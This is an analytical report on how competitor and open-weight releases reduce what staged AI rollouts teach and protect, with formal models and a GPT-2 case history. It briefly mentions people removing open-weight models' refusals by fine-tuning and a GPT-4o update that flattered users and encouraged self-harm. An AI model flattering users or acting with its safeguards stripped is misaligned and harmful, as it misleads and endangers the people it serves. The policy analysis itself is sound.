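# How competitor and open-weight releases reduce what a staged AI rollout can teach

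## What a staged rollout is for, and what a rival's release changes

In a staged rollout, a developer first releases an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a small group or in a limited form, then widens access after observing how people use it. In an early case in 2019, OpenAI, the American company that later launched ChatGPT, published its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

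Developers release AI models in stages because they cannot predict everything people will try to do with them. The same model can correct a student's grammar and write a thousand phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords). If a misuse turns up while five thousand people have the model, the developer may be able to block it before the model reaches five million.

Partway through a staged rollout, however, another developer may release a similar capability, as a product or as files that anyone can download, perhaps with few restrictions. The people the first developer was keeping out can then use that release instead. Whether the remaining stages still serve a purpose depends on what they were for.

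### How the stages work

The most common form of staged rollout gradually gives more people access. It often begins with trusted testers whom the developer picks, such as security researchers, academics and professionals in a sensitive field. They attack the system and report what they find, so the developer learns what skilled people can get out of it, but little about what strangers will want from it. Next, the developer admits ordinary applicants from a waitlist in batches, and can read the logs (records of requests and answers) to see what they ask for and how they get round the system's refusals. A paid beta adds heavier use and payment details, which help show who will spend money on misuse and whether a banned customer has come back under another name. General access reveals rarer cases, since a misuse that one person in a million attempts will most likely not appear among ten thousand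 users.

A developer can also stage a rollout by releasing smaller models before larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the reasoning OpenAI followed with GPT-2: performance tends to improve with size, so findings from a small model can guide what the developer does with a larger one. Once outsiders have a copy of the small model, the developer has no logs to read, so OpenAI watched public forums and had outside organisations study the model. Unlike a waitlist, this approach assumes that people will misuse the large model in roughly the ways they misuse the small one.

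*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places staged release on a scale of six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still see or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the system exists | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | Use a part or an early form, with more to follow | Depends on the stage |
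| Hosted | Type requests into an app or website that the developer runs | Can monitor use and withdraw access |
| Cloud or API (a channel through which other programs send requests) | Build the model into their own software, and sometimes adapt it | Can track users, cap their volume and cut them off |
| Downloadable | Run and change the model on their own machines | Little: use is hard to track, and users can disable safety controls |
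| Fully open | Have the model together with its training data and code | Little: the developer cannot restrict who gets it |

Staged release is a path through the other levels in this list more than a level of its own. Solaiman notes that GPT-2 began as a staged release and would now count as downloadable, and that OpenAI moved its image generator DALL·E 2 from hosted use to an API after seven months. The path is a staged rollout if the developer uses the time between levels, which Solaiman describes as time for monitoring malicious actors and researching possible harms. That time has no standard length, but Solaiman estimates that substantial research of this kind takes at least several weeks, often months and sometimes years.

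### Two purposes, and what each one needs

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three reasons for releasing systems step by step: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. A rival's release puts the first two at risk but not the third, since if anything it spreads the benefits faster. A staged rollout is supposed to teach the developer about misuse and limit exposure while the developer learns. Exposure here means the harm the public faces from a capability, whoever supplies it.

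The case for learning from real users rather than laboratory tests is that forecasts of misuse have been poor. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that misuse of its early commercial models often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that deployment had taught it far more than research alone would have. OpenAI was defending its own policy, so its comparison of deployment with research should be treated with some skepticism, but it had no obvious reason to invent the admission that it guessed wrong about misuse.

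Three conditions have to hold for this kind of learning to work. Some of the people who would misuse the system must be among its early users. The developer must be able to see what they do. The developer must also be willing and able to respond by changing the safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans) or delaying the next stage. This last condition matters because the learning value of a stage is how much its observations can improve the decision about the next one. If a company will release the system widely in June whatever the logs contain, the logs have no learning value for that decision.

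The first condition is hard to meet because the careful people a developer picks for the early stages are unlike the people it worries about. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, acknowledges that staged release may not reveal all possible uses. It proposes that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, partly so that testers can publish unflattering results without fear of losing it.

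Limiting exposure has different requirements. The access restrictions have to work, and Solaiman points out that they may not, because people share passwords and screens, and researchers who receive a model's files can pass them on. Somebody also has to use the delay to prepare, whether by repairing software, training staff or building detectors; otherwise the delay only postpones the harm. Finally, the capability must not be easy to get from anyone else.

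A rival's release mainly reduces how much harm a staged rollout can prevent. What a developer learns from the rollout depends on who uses its own system, but how much harm it prevents also depends on what every other supplier offers, which the developer can't control.

### Marginal risk

Researchers who study AI releases use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds beyond what existing alternatives already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without the new model, describes the defences already in place, gives evidence that the model adds risk, estimates how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The paper checked seven published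 studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those studies did not show, on their own, that open models had increased the risk, though the paper notes that this did not make them wrong.

The marginal risk of open models can differ from one misuse to another. In the same paper, Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to produce pictures of a particular person. The judgement about software flaws concerns the models of early 2024 and is now dated, but the method still applies.

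When a rival releases a comparable system, the marginal risk of the first developer's own release drops at once, because the capability is already available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, accepts this reasoning and calls an open model's net added risk minimal where the model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But that same availability increases exposure, so a developer that watches only marginal risk will see its own release growing safer while the public's situation gets worse.

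According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, small increases in marginal risk can add up over time to a substantial increase in overall risk. If ten companies each compare their model with the one released just before it, all ten may find that they add almost no risk, but none will have compared the tenth model with what was available before the first. A finding of low marginal risk can therefore be correct for each release and still be a poor guide for the industry.

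### Why open weights differ from a rival's product

A rival's hosted product damages a staged rollout less than an open-weight release does. The rival keeps its own logs and can ban customers, repair the system or withdraw it. The first developer can no longer see the users who left, but the rival can, and if it publishes reports of abuse or shares them privately, the first developer recovers some of the lost information. The public also keeps whatever protection the rival's safeguards provide.

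A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine its answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and modify it outside the developer's control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what changes once the weights are public. The developer receives no logs and has no accounts to ban. Users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model, a step Casper and colleagues call trivial. They can also remove the refusals trained into the model by fine-tuning it, a short round of further training on examples they choose.

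A developer also cannot take back a model once it has published the weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Casper and colleagues do not allege a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, but if evaluators had found one, OpenAI would have had to publish a corrected version and hope that people switched.

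Some monitoring and removal are still possible after a model's weights are released, so "no logs, no bans, no recall" is slightly too strong. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where people run open models: their own machines, rented general-purpose servers, and companies that specialise in hosting models. By default, the developer sees nothing in any of them, but a specialist host knows which models it is running and could agree to some monitoring. Websites can also take down harmful versions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this deters many casual offenders but does not stop motivated ones from finding a copy elsewhere.

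Hardware costs also slow the spread of a capability. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that running DeepSeek v3, a large open-weight model from China, took eight specialist chips costing at least $256,000, not counting servers. A would-be fraudster will not buy those, but he may not need to. Much smaller models trained to imitate a large one can run on a personal computer, and Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people without its skills or budget. How much the expense delays the spread of a frontier capability has to be measured, and probably varies with the size of the model.

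A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still stage its rollout by first offering the model through its own servers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a paper on the misuse of video generators, argues that this lets the developer watch real users, spot emerging patterns of misuse and refine its safety measures before the full release. Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer directly observe new users or correct a mistake.

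### The claim in its strong and weak forms

In its strong form, the claim is that a comparable rival release ends both purposes of a staged rollout. On this view, restricting access protects nobody, because the people the developer refuses go to the rival. Nor can anything the developer observes improve a decision that still matters, since the capability is available whatever it decides. An early form of this argument appears in the 2019 GPT-2 report, where Solaiman and colleagues wrote that motivated actors could replicate the model even if OpenAI chose not to release it.

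The half about protection depends heavily on the word "comparable". The rival system has to be as good at the particular misuse in question, which is different from scoring as well on general tests, and the people concerned must have the money and skill to use it. The effect of restriction depends on the substitution share, the fraction of would-be misusers refused by one developer who can carry out the same misuse with the rival's system. Restriction achieves very little if nearly all of them can, but if only a third can, the developer is still holding back the other two thirds, and the strong claim is false for that case.

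A developer can still learn from a staged rollout after a rival releases a comparable model. The users who stay can show it how people get past its refusals and which mistakes honest customers run into. Some misusers will stay too, because they use whatever tool is in front of them. But if the most determined ones leave for an open-weight model, the logs will contain less misuse, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the capability is safer than it had feared.

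A weaker claim is that rival releases shorten a staged rollout's useful life without ending it. The rollout can still serve both purposes during the head start, the time between a capability's first restricted use and its appearance in a system without comparable restrictions. But the stages may not fit within that time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, and Solaiman estimates that serious research between stages takes weeks to years.

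Another weak version of the claim is that a rival's release ends only one of the rollout's purposes. The rollout might stop protecting the public while the developer still learns from it, if misusers have an alternative but enough of them stay anyway. The reverse can also happen. If the rival's model is too expensive for most offenders, restriction would still work, but the first developer might lose customers, hurry to general access and never act on what its logs contain. A rival's release may also add to what everyone knows by showing what people do with a capability at full scale. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models draw on such evidence, including abuse on comparable hosted systems and modified versions that appear on public sites. This evidence comes late because the harm it records has already reached the public.

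Several kinds of evidence can help determine which version is right. Formal models can show how large the substitution share must be before waiting stops being worthwhile, but not how large it is. Case histories, from GPT-2 to the restricted cyber models of 2026 such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, record what developers learned and when rivals arrived. There are few of them, and no one can rerun them without the rival. Capability comparisons measure the head start, but testers first have to try to remove an open-weight model's safeguards and make it better at harmful tasks, because an attacker would use that version.

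Observed misuse would be the most direct evidence, but it is also the most lopsided. Companies can report abuse they find in their logs, while nobody holds logs for a model on a private machine, so a short list of incidents involving open weights is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Finally, developers' rules show what they have promised to do when a competitor releases a model first. A company that relaxes its safeguards after a rival's release evidently either believes the strong claim or finds it convenient.

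## The argument in formal terms: information, substitution and waiting

The strong form of the argument is that once a rival has released a comparable model, a staged rollout no longer protects anyone or teaches the developer anything. The worked examples below put numbers on both claims to show what each depends on. Their figures are invented unless the text names a published source.

### How much misuse restriction still stops

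Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a capability if they could get it, and the first stage of a rollout admits 20 of them. If nobody else offers the capability, restricting access stops the other 980. If a rival then releases a similar system and 784 of those people (80%) use it for the same purpose, restricting access stops only 196.

With N would-be misusers, an admitted fraction a and a substitution share s, the number of people that restriction stops is

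N × (1 − a) × (1 − s)

The developer sets a, but other companies largely set s, and once s is high the developer's own strictness matters little. Shutting out the last 20 misusers would stop 20 more people if there were no rival, but only four more at a substitution share of 80%, because the other 16 would go to the rival.

Whether 196 people is a lot depends on the misuse. Delaying a useful product is hardly worth it to stop that many people from writing fake restaurant reviews, but it plainly is if they want help with a pathogen. So the strong claim holds only if the substitution share is so close to 100% that the remainder doesn't matter for the harm in question.

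The formula gives everyone equal weight, but people differ in how much harm they would do. Suppose that 80 of the 980 are skilled offenders, each of whom would do ten times the harm of one of the 900 casual offenders. If one casual offender's harm is one unit, the total is 1,700 units. The substitution share is 80% because 784 people succeed with the rival's system, but the harm that restriction prevents depends on who those people are. If they include all 80 skilled offenders, restriction prevents 196 units, or 12% of the harm. If the rival's system is easy to use but too weak for skilled work, so that all 784 are casual offenders, restriction prevents 916 units, or 54%.

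An analyst therefore has to ask who moves as well as how many. Figures for s are scarce, partly because, as Tse and colleagues note, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives.

### How fast substitutes arrive

The substitution share also grows with time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives each group a constant rate, λ, at which its members obtain an adequate substitute for a restricted model. After t years, the chance that a given member has one is 1 − e^(−λt). The rate λ is the sum of the rates for independent routes to a substitute, such as theft, paid access through an intermediary or a competitor's release, so a competitor's release raises λ for everyone who can use it.

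Commey's illustrative rate at which well-resourced attackers find a substitute is 0.95 a year, an average wait of just over a year. At that rate, 38% of them have one after six months and 61% after twelve. For ordinary defenders, such as volunteer software maintainers, the illustrative rate is 0.70, and about half have one after a year. Restriction keeps out defenders as well as criminals, so it gives attackers a lead when they find substitutes faster. Within the model, Commey proves that attackers have the capability for longer than defenders (counting later time for less) exactly when attackers' rate is higher.

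This doesn't mean the developer should release the model, because casual offenders have few other routes and an open release gives them nearly the whole capability at once. Commey derives a threshold for how quickly skilled attackers find substitutes. Society does better with controlled access below that threshold and with broad release above it. If casual misuse or irreversible harm is bad enough, there is no threshold, and controlled access is better however quickly skilled attackers find substitutes.

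Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumed inputs. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.3% of the combinations where attackers' substitution was slowest relative to defenders' (the bottom quarter of the range) and in 12.9% where it was fastest. The amount of casual misuse mattered more. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter for casual misuse and 38.2% in the highest. These percentages are not probabilities, and Commey shows that they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones.

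Two of Commey's assumptions don't fit a rival's release well. The model assumes that attackers and defenders acquire substitutes independently, but when a rival publishes weights, everyone can get them on the same day. It also sets casual misuse under controlled access at 4% of its level under an unrestricted open release, whatever other companies do. An unrestricted consumer product from a rival would help casual offenders most, so the model probably overstates how much controlled access still achieves after one appears.

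### What a head start is worth

A head start protects people only if defenders do something with it. For a policy that gives selected defenders the model first, Commey calculates the chance that they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers substitute at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, that chance is

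μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With quick defenders (μ = 2.5) and slow attacker substitution (λ = 0.95), a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast substitution (λ = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited window would succeed only one time in nine. The length of a head start is therefore a poor measure of its value.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use a model of software security to look more closely at what defenders do with the time. A laboratory chooses how long to give a new AI model only to defenders while attackers use the previous one. Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks while users install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Each attempt at a step takes one week and succeeds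 with a probability that depends on the AI model.

The order of access matters with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An attacker using it has a 0.31 probability per week of finding a flaw and a 0.26 probability per week of writing the exploit, so the two steps take about seven weeks on average (1/0.31 + 1/0.26). A defender using it needs about ten weeks to ship a patch, so if both sides have it, the attacker usually finishes first. An attacker limited to the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly twelve weeks on average, and the race is then roughly even. In the full model, an early release to defenders cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. Giving every side successively better models, from GPT-4o up to Mythos Preview, raised it from 0.27 to 0.34.

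The weekly probabilities are rough estimates that Landolt and colleagues got by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and work from published test results. In their simulations, an early release to defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the random draws around those estimates, so its ranking is more certain than the size of its advantage.

Landolt and colleagues model a single laboratory and leave competition between laboratories to future work, but the model's logic extends easily to a rival. The benefit comes from the gap between defenders' and attackers' tools, and a rival that gives attackers an equally capable AI model closes that gap immediately, whatever window the first laboratory chose. In the model, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks when there were two flaws. Open-weight models now trail comparable closed ones by four to seven months, according to figures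 Commey cites from the UK's AI Security Institute, so a developer might get the whole window or lose the last part of it.

### What a quiet stage is evidence of

The second half of the strong claim concerns learning and needs a separate example. Suppose misuse of a capability is either common, at 10 cases per 10,000 users, or rare, at 1 per 10,000, and the developer initially thinks the two rates are equally likely. It admits 10,000 users and sees no misuse.

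If the cases are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. When the expected number is m, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m). With common misuse the developer expects 10 cases, and the chance of a clean record is about 1 in 22,000. With rare misuse it expects 1, and the chance is 37%. A clean record is therefore very strong evidence that misuse is rare, since it is e^9, or about 8,100, times as likely in that case.

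Now suppose that a rival's release has already drawn off 90% of the misusers, whichever rate is true. The developer then expects 1 case if misuse is common and 0.1 if it is rare, so the chances of seeing none are 37% and 90%. Seeing no cases now favours the rare rate by only e^0.9, or about 2.5 to 1. Having begun at even odds, the developer should still put a 29% probability on misuse being common.

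Finding a few cases changes the picture more sharply still.

| Cases among 10,000 users | No rival | Rival has drawn off 90% of misusers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,100 to 1 for rare misuse | 2.5 to 1 for rare misuse |
| One | 810 to 1 for rare misuse | 4 to 1 for common misuse |
| Three | 8 to 1 for rare misuse | 400 to 1 for common misuse |

If no misusers have left, a single case is reassuring, because common misuse would have produced about ten. After the departures, a single case is a warning, so a developer that doesn't know how many misusers have left can't tell how to interpret it.

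The developer could make up for the lost information by admitting more people. If a fraction d of the misusers has left for other models, the strength of a clean record depends on the number of users multiplied by (1 − d). With 90% gone, the developer needs 100,000 users to learn what it would have learned from 10,000. But an early stage is meant to keep the number of users small.

The depleted stage still measures misuse of this product, but it no longer measures the harm the capability could do if people had no alternative. While most misusers are elsewhere, the product will see at worst 1 case per 10,000 users, and the developer can plan the size of its abuse team on that basis. If the rival closes its service, raises its prices or starts banning people, the misusers may come back, and the rate on this product could rise tenfold without any change to the product.

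This argument assumes that the rival draws off the same fraction of misusers under both hypotheses. But misuse might be common precisely because organised groups are behind it, and those groups may be the quickest to switch to the rival. Suppose that 99% of misusers leave if misuse is common and 50% leave if it is rare. The developer then expects 0.1 cases if misuse is common and 0.5 if it is rare. A clean record is therefore weak evidence, by about 1.5 to 1, that misuse is common, which is the opposite of what most people would guess.

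### Blurred causes and decisions already made

Besides its logs, a developer can learn from harm out in the world. If only one developer offers a capability and complaints about a certain fraud rise after it widens access, it has good reason to suspect its own product. In the first example, 20 misusers had the developer's system and 784 had the rival's. If all of them are equally active, about one incident in 40 comes from the developer's system. The developer can then learn almost nothing from a rise in complaints about whether its safeguards work, unless the incidents can be traced to the system that produced them. It could also miss a real failure of those safeguards among the rival's cases.

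The other loss occurs even when the evidence is perfect. Suppose the developer will delay general access only if the delay stops at least 500 misusers, because delay also burdens honest users. It doesn't know whether there are 1,000 would-be misusers or 100. Without a rival, a delay stops 980 in the first case and 98 in the second, so the developer should delay only in the first. With a substitution share of 80%, a delay stops 196 or about 20, so the developer releases in both cases. Even if it could determine the number of would-be misusers with certainty from its logs, that evidence would have no learning value for this decision.

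A rival's release makes a finding useless only for decisions that the finding can no longer change, so this argument depends on where the cut-off lies. If the developer would delay in order to stop 100 people, then 196 is above the cut-off and 20 is below it, and the logs could again change the decision. They also matter for smaller decisions, such as which requests to refuse and which accounts to ban, since some misusers will stay whatever the rival offers.

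### Somebody else's experiment

The misusers who left the first product are still active, but their cases now occur on the rival's. In the Poisson example, the developer expects 1 case in its own logs if misuse is common and 0.1 if it is rare, and the rival will receive the other 9 or 0.9. If the rival looked for those cases, found none and said so, the two records together would favour rare misuse by the original 8,100 to 1. If the rival's monitoring caught only half of the cases, the combined figure would be about 140 to 1, which is still strong evidence. Whether the information is lost therefore depends on whether the rival looks for cases and reports what it finds. When misusers move to an open-weight model running on private machines, no company has logs to check.

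A cautious developer can gain even more than it lost, because it can learn from a rival's wide release without running the experiment itself. Economists have studied this situation for decades as strategic experimentation, usually with a model called the two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Each player repeatedly chooses between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one whose quality nobody knows yet. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended the model to many players who can see one another's results. Information then becomes a public good, like street lighting, and each player is tempted to let the others provide it.

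Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, solved a simpler version where the shortfall is easy to calculate. A good risky option produces successes at random times and a bad one never does, so a single success proves to everyone that the option is good. Their example is health authorities testing a new drug, each of which can read the others' results. Everyone grows more pessimistic as long as no success arrives, and the question is how pessimistic they must become before they stop trying.

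If a safe option pays 1, a good risky option pays 2 on average, and the discount rate equals the rate at which successes arrive (all invented values), the paper's formulas give the following stopping points. A player who cared only about today's payoff would quit once the chance that the risky option is good fell to 50%. A lone player who also valued the information would continue until it fell to 33%. Five players acting as a team would continue until 14%, because each result helps all five. But if the five act separately, they stop at 33% in the equilibrium where they all behave alike, just as a lone player would. They therefore stop too early and sometimes abandon an option that would have benefited them all.

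For AI releases, the most informative news is usually bad, because people learn much more from a wave of fraud than from a success. In *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady (2015) study this case. Players watch for failures that arrive at random to work out whether a new technology's failure rate is high or low. The model has the same structure as the Poisson example above, but with several players who each choose their level of exposure.

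Besides free-riding, Bolton and Harris found an encouragement effect, in which a player may experiment more now to bring forward the experiments that others will do later. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) sets out two conditions for this effect. The pioneer's experiments must bring the others back to the risky option, and what the others then learn must be useful to the pioneer. In Keller, Rady and Cripps's version the effect vanishes, because only a success would bring the others back, and after a success the pioneer has nothing left to learn. A developer that publishes its misuse findings in the hope that others will publish theirs is relying on something like the encouragement effect.

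The prediction of too little experimentation also depends on the standard assumption that players base their choices only on what everybody currently believes, and not on who did their share last time. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner and co-authors, 2019) shows that without this assumption, fully efficient experimentation can be an equilibrium, at least where payoffs carry some continuous random noise. A few AI companies that know one another well and deal with one another repeatedly might achieve this, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

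Three other assumptions in these models fit AI badly. The first is that every player's risky option is of the same quality, so one player's result settles the matter for all. A rival's release is informative about what people do with a capability, but much less so about whether the first developer's filters hold. The second is that all results are public, whereas a company's logs are private. The third is that one player's experiment affects the others only through what they learn from it. A real rival also takes customers from the first developer, and the public bears the harm from the release while other developers learn from it.

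Releasing and learning also go together in the bandit models, since a player who tries the risky option automatically sees what happens. But an AI company can publish weights and never look at what people do with them, so the industry could have many releases and still have the shortage of information that the economists predict.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Waiting and watching works only if somebody's early release is a useful experiment and not a disaster, so it matters who is likely to go first. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take an action that affects them all. Each judges separately whether the action is good. If it is harmful, the agents who judge correctly do nothing and the one who most overestimates its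 value goes ahead. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, the landowner who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859 when many others could have done so and hadn't.

If each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly thinking an action good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of an action whose true value is −1, which agents judge with normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then wrongly thinks the action good 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent takes it is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten.

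A staged rollout is one way to reduce a developer's error, so the model can be used to estimate how much one careful company helps. Suppose one of the four developers halves its error by running a staged rollout and keeps the findings to itself. The chance that someone makes the harmful release falls only from 50% to 42%, because the other three are as likely to make it as before. If all four could use findings that good, the chance would fall to between 2% and 9%, depending on how far their remaining errors coincide. The rollout therefore mostly protects the company that ran it unless the findings are shared.

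Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents in this position make themselves harder to persuade. In their example, good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand, and the errors in the agents' estimates have the same spread as the actions' true values. Two agents should then each act only if they estimate the value at above 0.54, and four agents only above 1. These thresholds work if all the agents know the set-up and follow the same rule. A developer that adopts a stricter standard on its own removes only one source of error.

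Two essays on LessWrong, an online forum, push back against the argument from the unilateralist's curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in collective action as such, when agents who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. This is correct for such agents, but a company under commercial pressure is unlikely to be one. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Some of the people who went ahead alone were right, and a rule that would have prevented the release of the rabbits might have stopped them too.

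For AI models, the unilateralist's curse applies most strongly to the first release of a capability, especially when the weights are open. Bostrom and colleagues say the problem is worse when nobody can undo the action, and publishing weights cannot be undone. After the first release, the capability is available whatever other developers do. Their own releases then matter to the extent that the first is an imperfect substitute for them, so the formula for exposure applies again.

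### The cost of waiting in a race

Unlike the unilateralist's curse, in which nobody is selfish, race models assume that developers are selfish. They explain why a developer might cut a staged rollout short even when it would like to know more.

Economists call the value of waiting for information option value. Suppose that a wide release earns a company 10 if the capability is benign and costs it 20 if the capability is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 25%. Releasing at once is worth 2.5 on average. If one more stage would reveal whether the capability is harmful, waiting is worth 7.5 on average, because the company earns the 10 three times out of four and avoids the loss. A rival may take part of the market in the meantime, but the company should still wait unless it expects to lose more than two-thirds of the benefit.

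Suppose instead that the harm falls mostly on other people and the company bears only a tenth of it, so that it loses 2 from a harmful release. Releasing at once is then worth 7 to the company and waiting is still worth 7.5, so the prospect of losing just 7% of the market to a rival is enough to make it release at once. The rival has this much influence because the company bears so little of the damage.

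Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, applies this reasoning to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Standard theory predicts that great uncertainty makes investors delay, but Tan observes that the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging the risk of catastrophe. Tan explains this as a pre-emption game, in which waiting is less valuable for everyone because others may not wait, so each side moves early.

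*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a small race game between two companies, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han. In each round, the companies simultaneously choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development moves a company 1.5 steps towards the finish, and safe development moves it 1 step. Each company earns 1.0 per round if both are safe and 2.0 if both are unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe development therefore earns a company 1.4 more per round whatever the other does, and also gets it to the finish sooner. Its only drawback is a risk that builds up for the company that chooses it.

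If the game is read as a model of staged rollouts, with a careful rollout as the safe choice, a rival's recklessness doesn't increase what a company gains from a round of haste. The company would gain from haste even if its rival were careful. Its own accumulated risk holds it back, though other people bear much of the risk from misuse. If the payoffs were changed so that two safe companies earned more than two unsafe ones, an agreement between them could help both even before any disaster.

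*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts the industry as a whole towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Below a critical market size, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI; above it, they race even though reaching it has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes the arrival more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

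Much of this follows from treating speed and safety as rival uses of the same money and staff. That assumption fits a company whose engineers can either read abuse logs or build the next model, but it fits less well where the logs also help improve the product, as when engineers learn from them that a filter is refusing honest customers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also model a contest for a single prize, whereas a company that is second to market with a cyber tool or a voice generator can still do good business, and so has more room to wait.

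Neither of the two formal models closest to staged release combines learning with competition. Landolt and colleagues model a single laboratory, and the laboratory in Commey's model sets its policy at the start and doesn't revise it based on what it observes. A developer that can learn from each stage and expects a rival to release a model at some unknown date has a reason to learn early, while misusers are still using its own model and can be observed. In the Poisson example, a clean record from 1,000 users before the rival's release is as strong as one from 10,000 users after it.

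## Case histories: text, images and voices, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI staged the release of a text generator in 2019, an image generator in 2022 and a voice cloner from 2023 onwards. Each time, someone else offered a similar capability with fewer restrictions before OpenAI had finished. OpenAI explained its decisions publicly at the time, so readers can compare the dates of its stages with those of its rivals' releases, and its stated reasons with other explanations.

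### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). OpenAI published only the smallest version, about a twelfth the size, and withheld the larger versions' weights, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use the large model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam.

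OpenAI wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its results and publish them. It said its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the consequences. From the start, the company was trying to gain time, without knowing how much, and didn't claim that withholding the model would keep the capability out of circulation.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Many said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to get publicity.

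OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. By May it was also sharing the two largest versions privately with outside partners, which came to include Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The standard agreement required partners to report on their research every four weeks and to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. Partners needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. Many companies would impose stricter terms, but OpenAI still decided which findings about its own model were safe to publish.

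Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. When OpenAI published the full model, it said the small gain over the 774-million version had made it more inclined to do so. Solaiman and colleagues say the gain was small because larger models mainly made fewer factual errors, and readers cared more about whether a story was plausible than whether it was accurate. Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away.

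The Cornell result affected the decision, so it had learning value in the sense that matters here. It also shows how the baseline of a marginal comparison can shift. The last step looked small partly because OpenAI itself had published the 774-million-parameter version in August. Compared with the version that was public before then, the full model scored 0.84 points higher, a gain more than four times as large.

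Researchers at Middlebury trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The adapted models produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. Although this demonstrated that the model could do harm, OpenAI published the full version. In August OpenAI had written that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, might change its plan to publish the full model within a few months. It didn't say what kind of finding would be serious enough to change the plan, so it is hard to judge how open the decision was.

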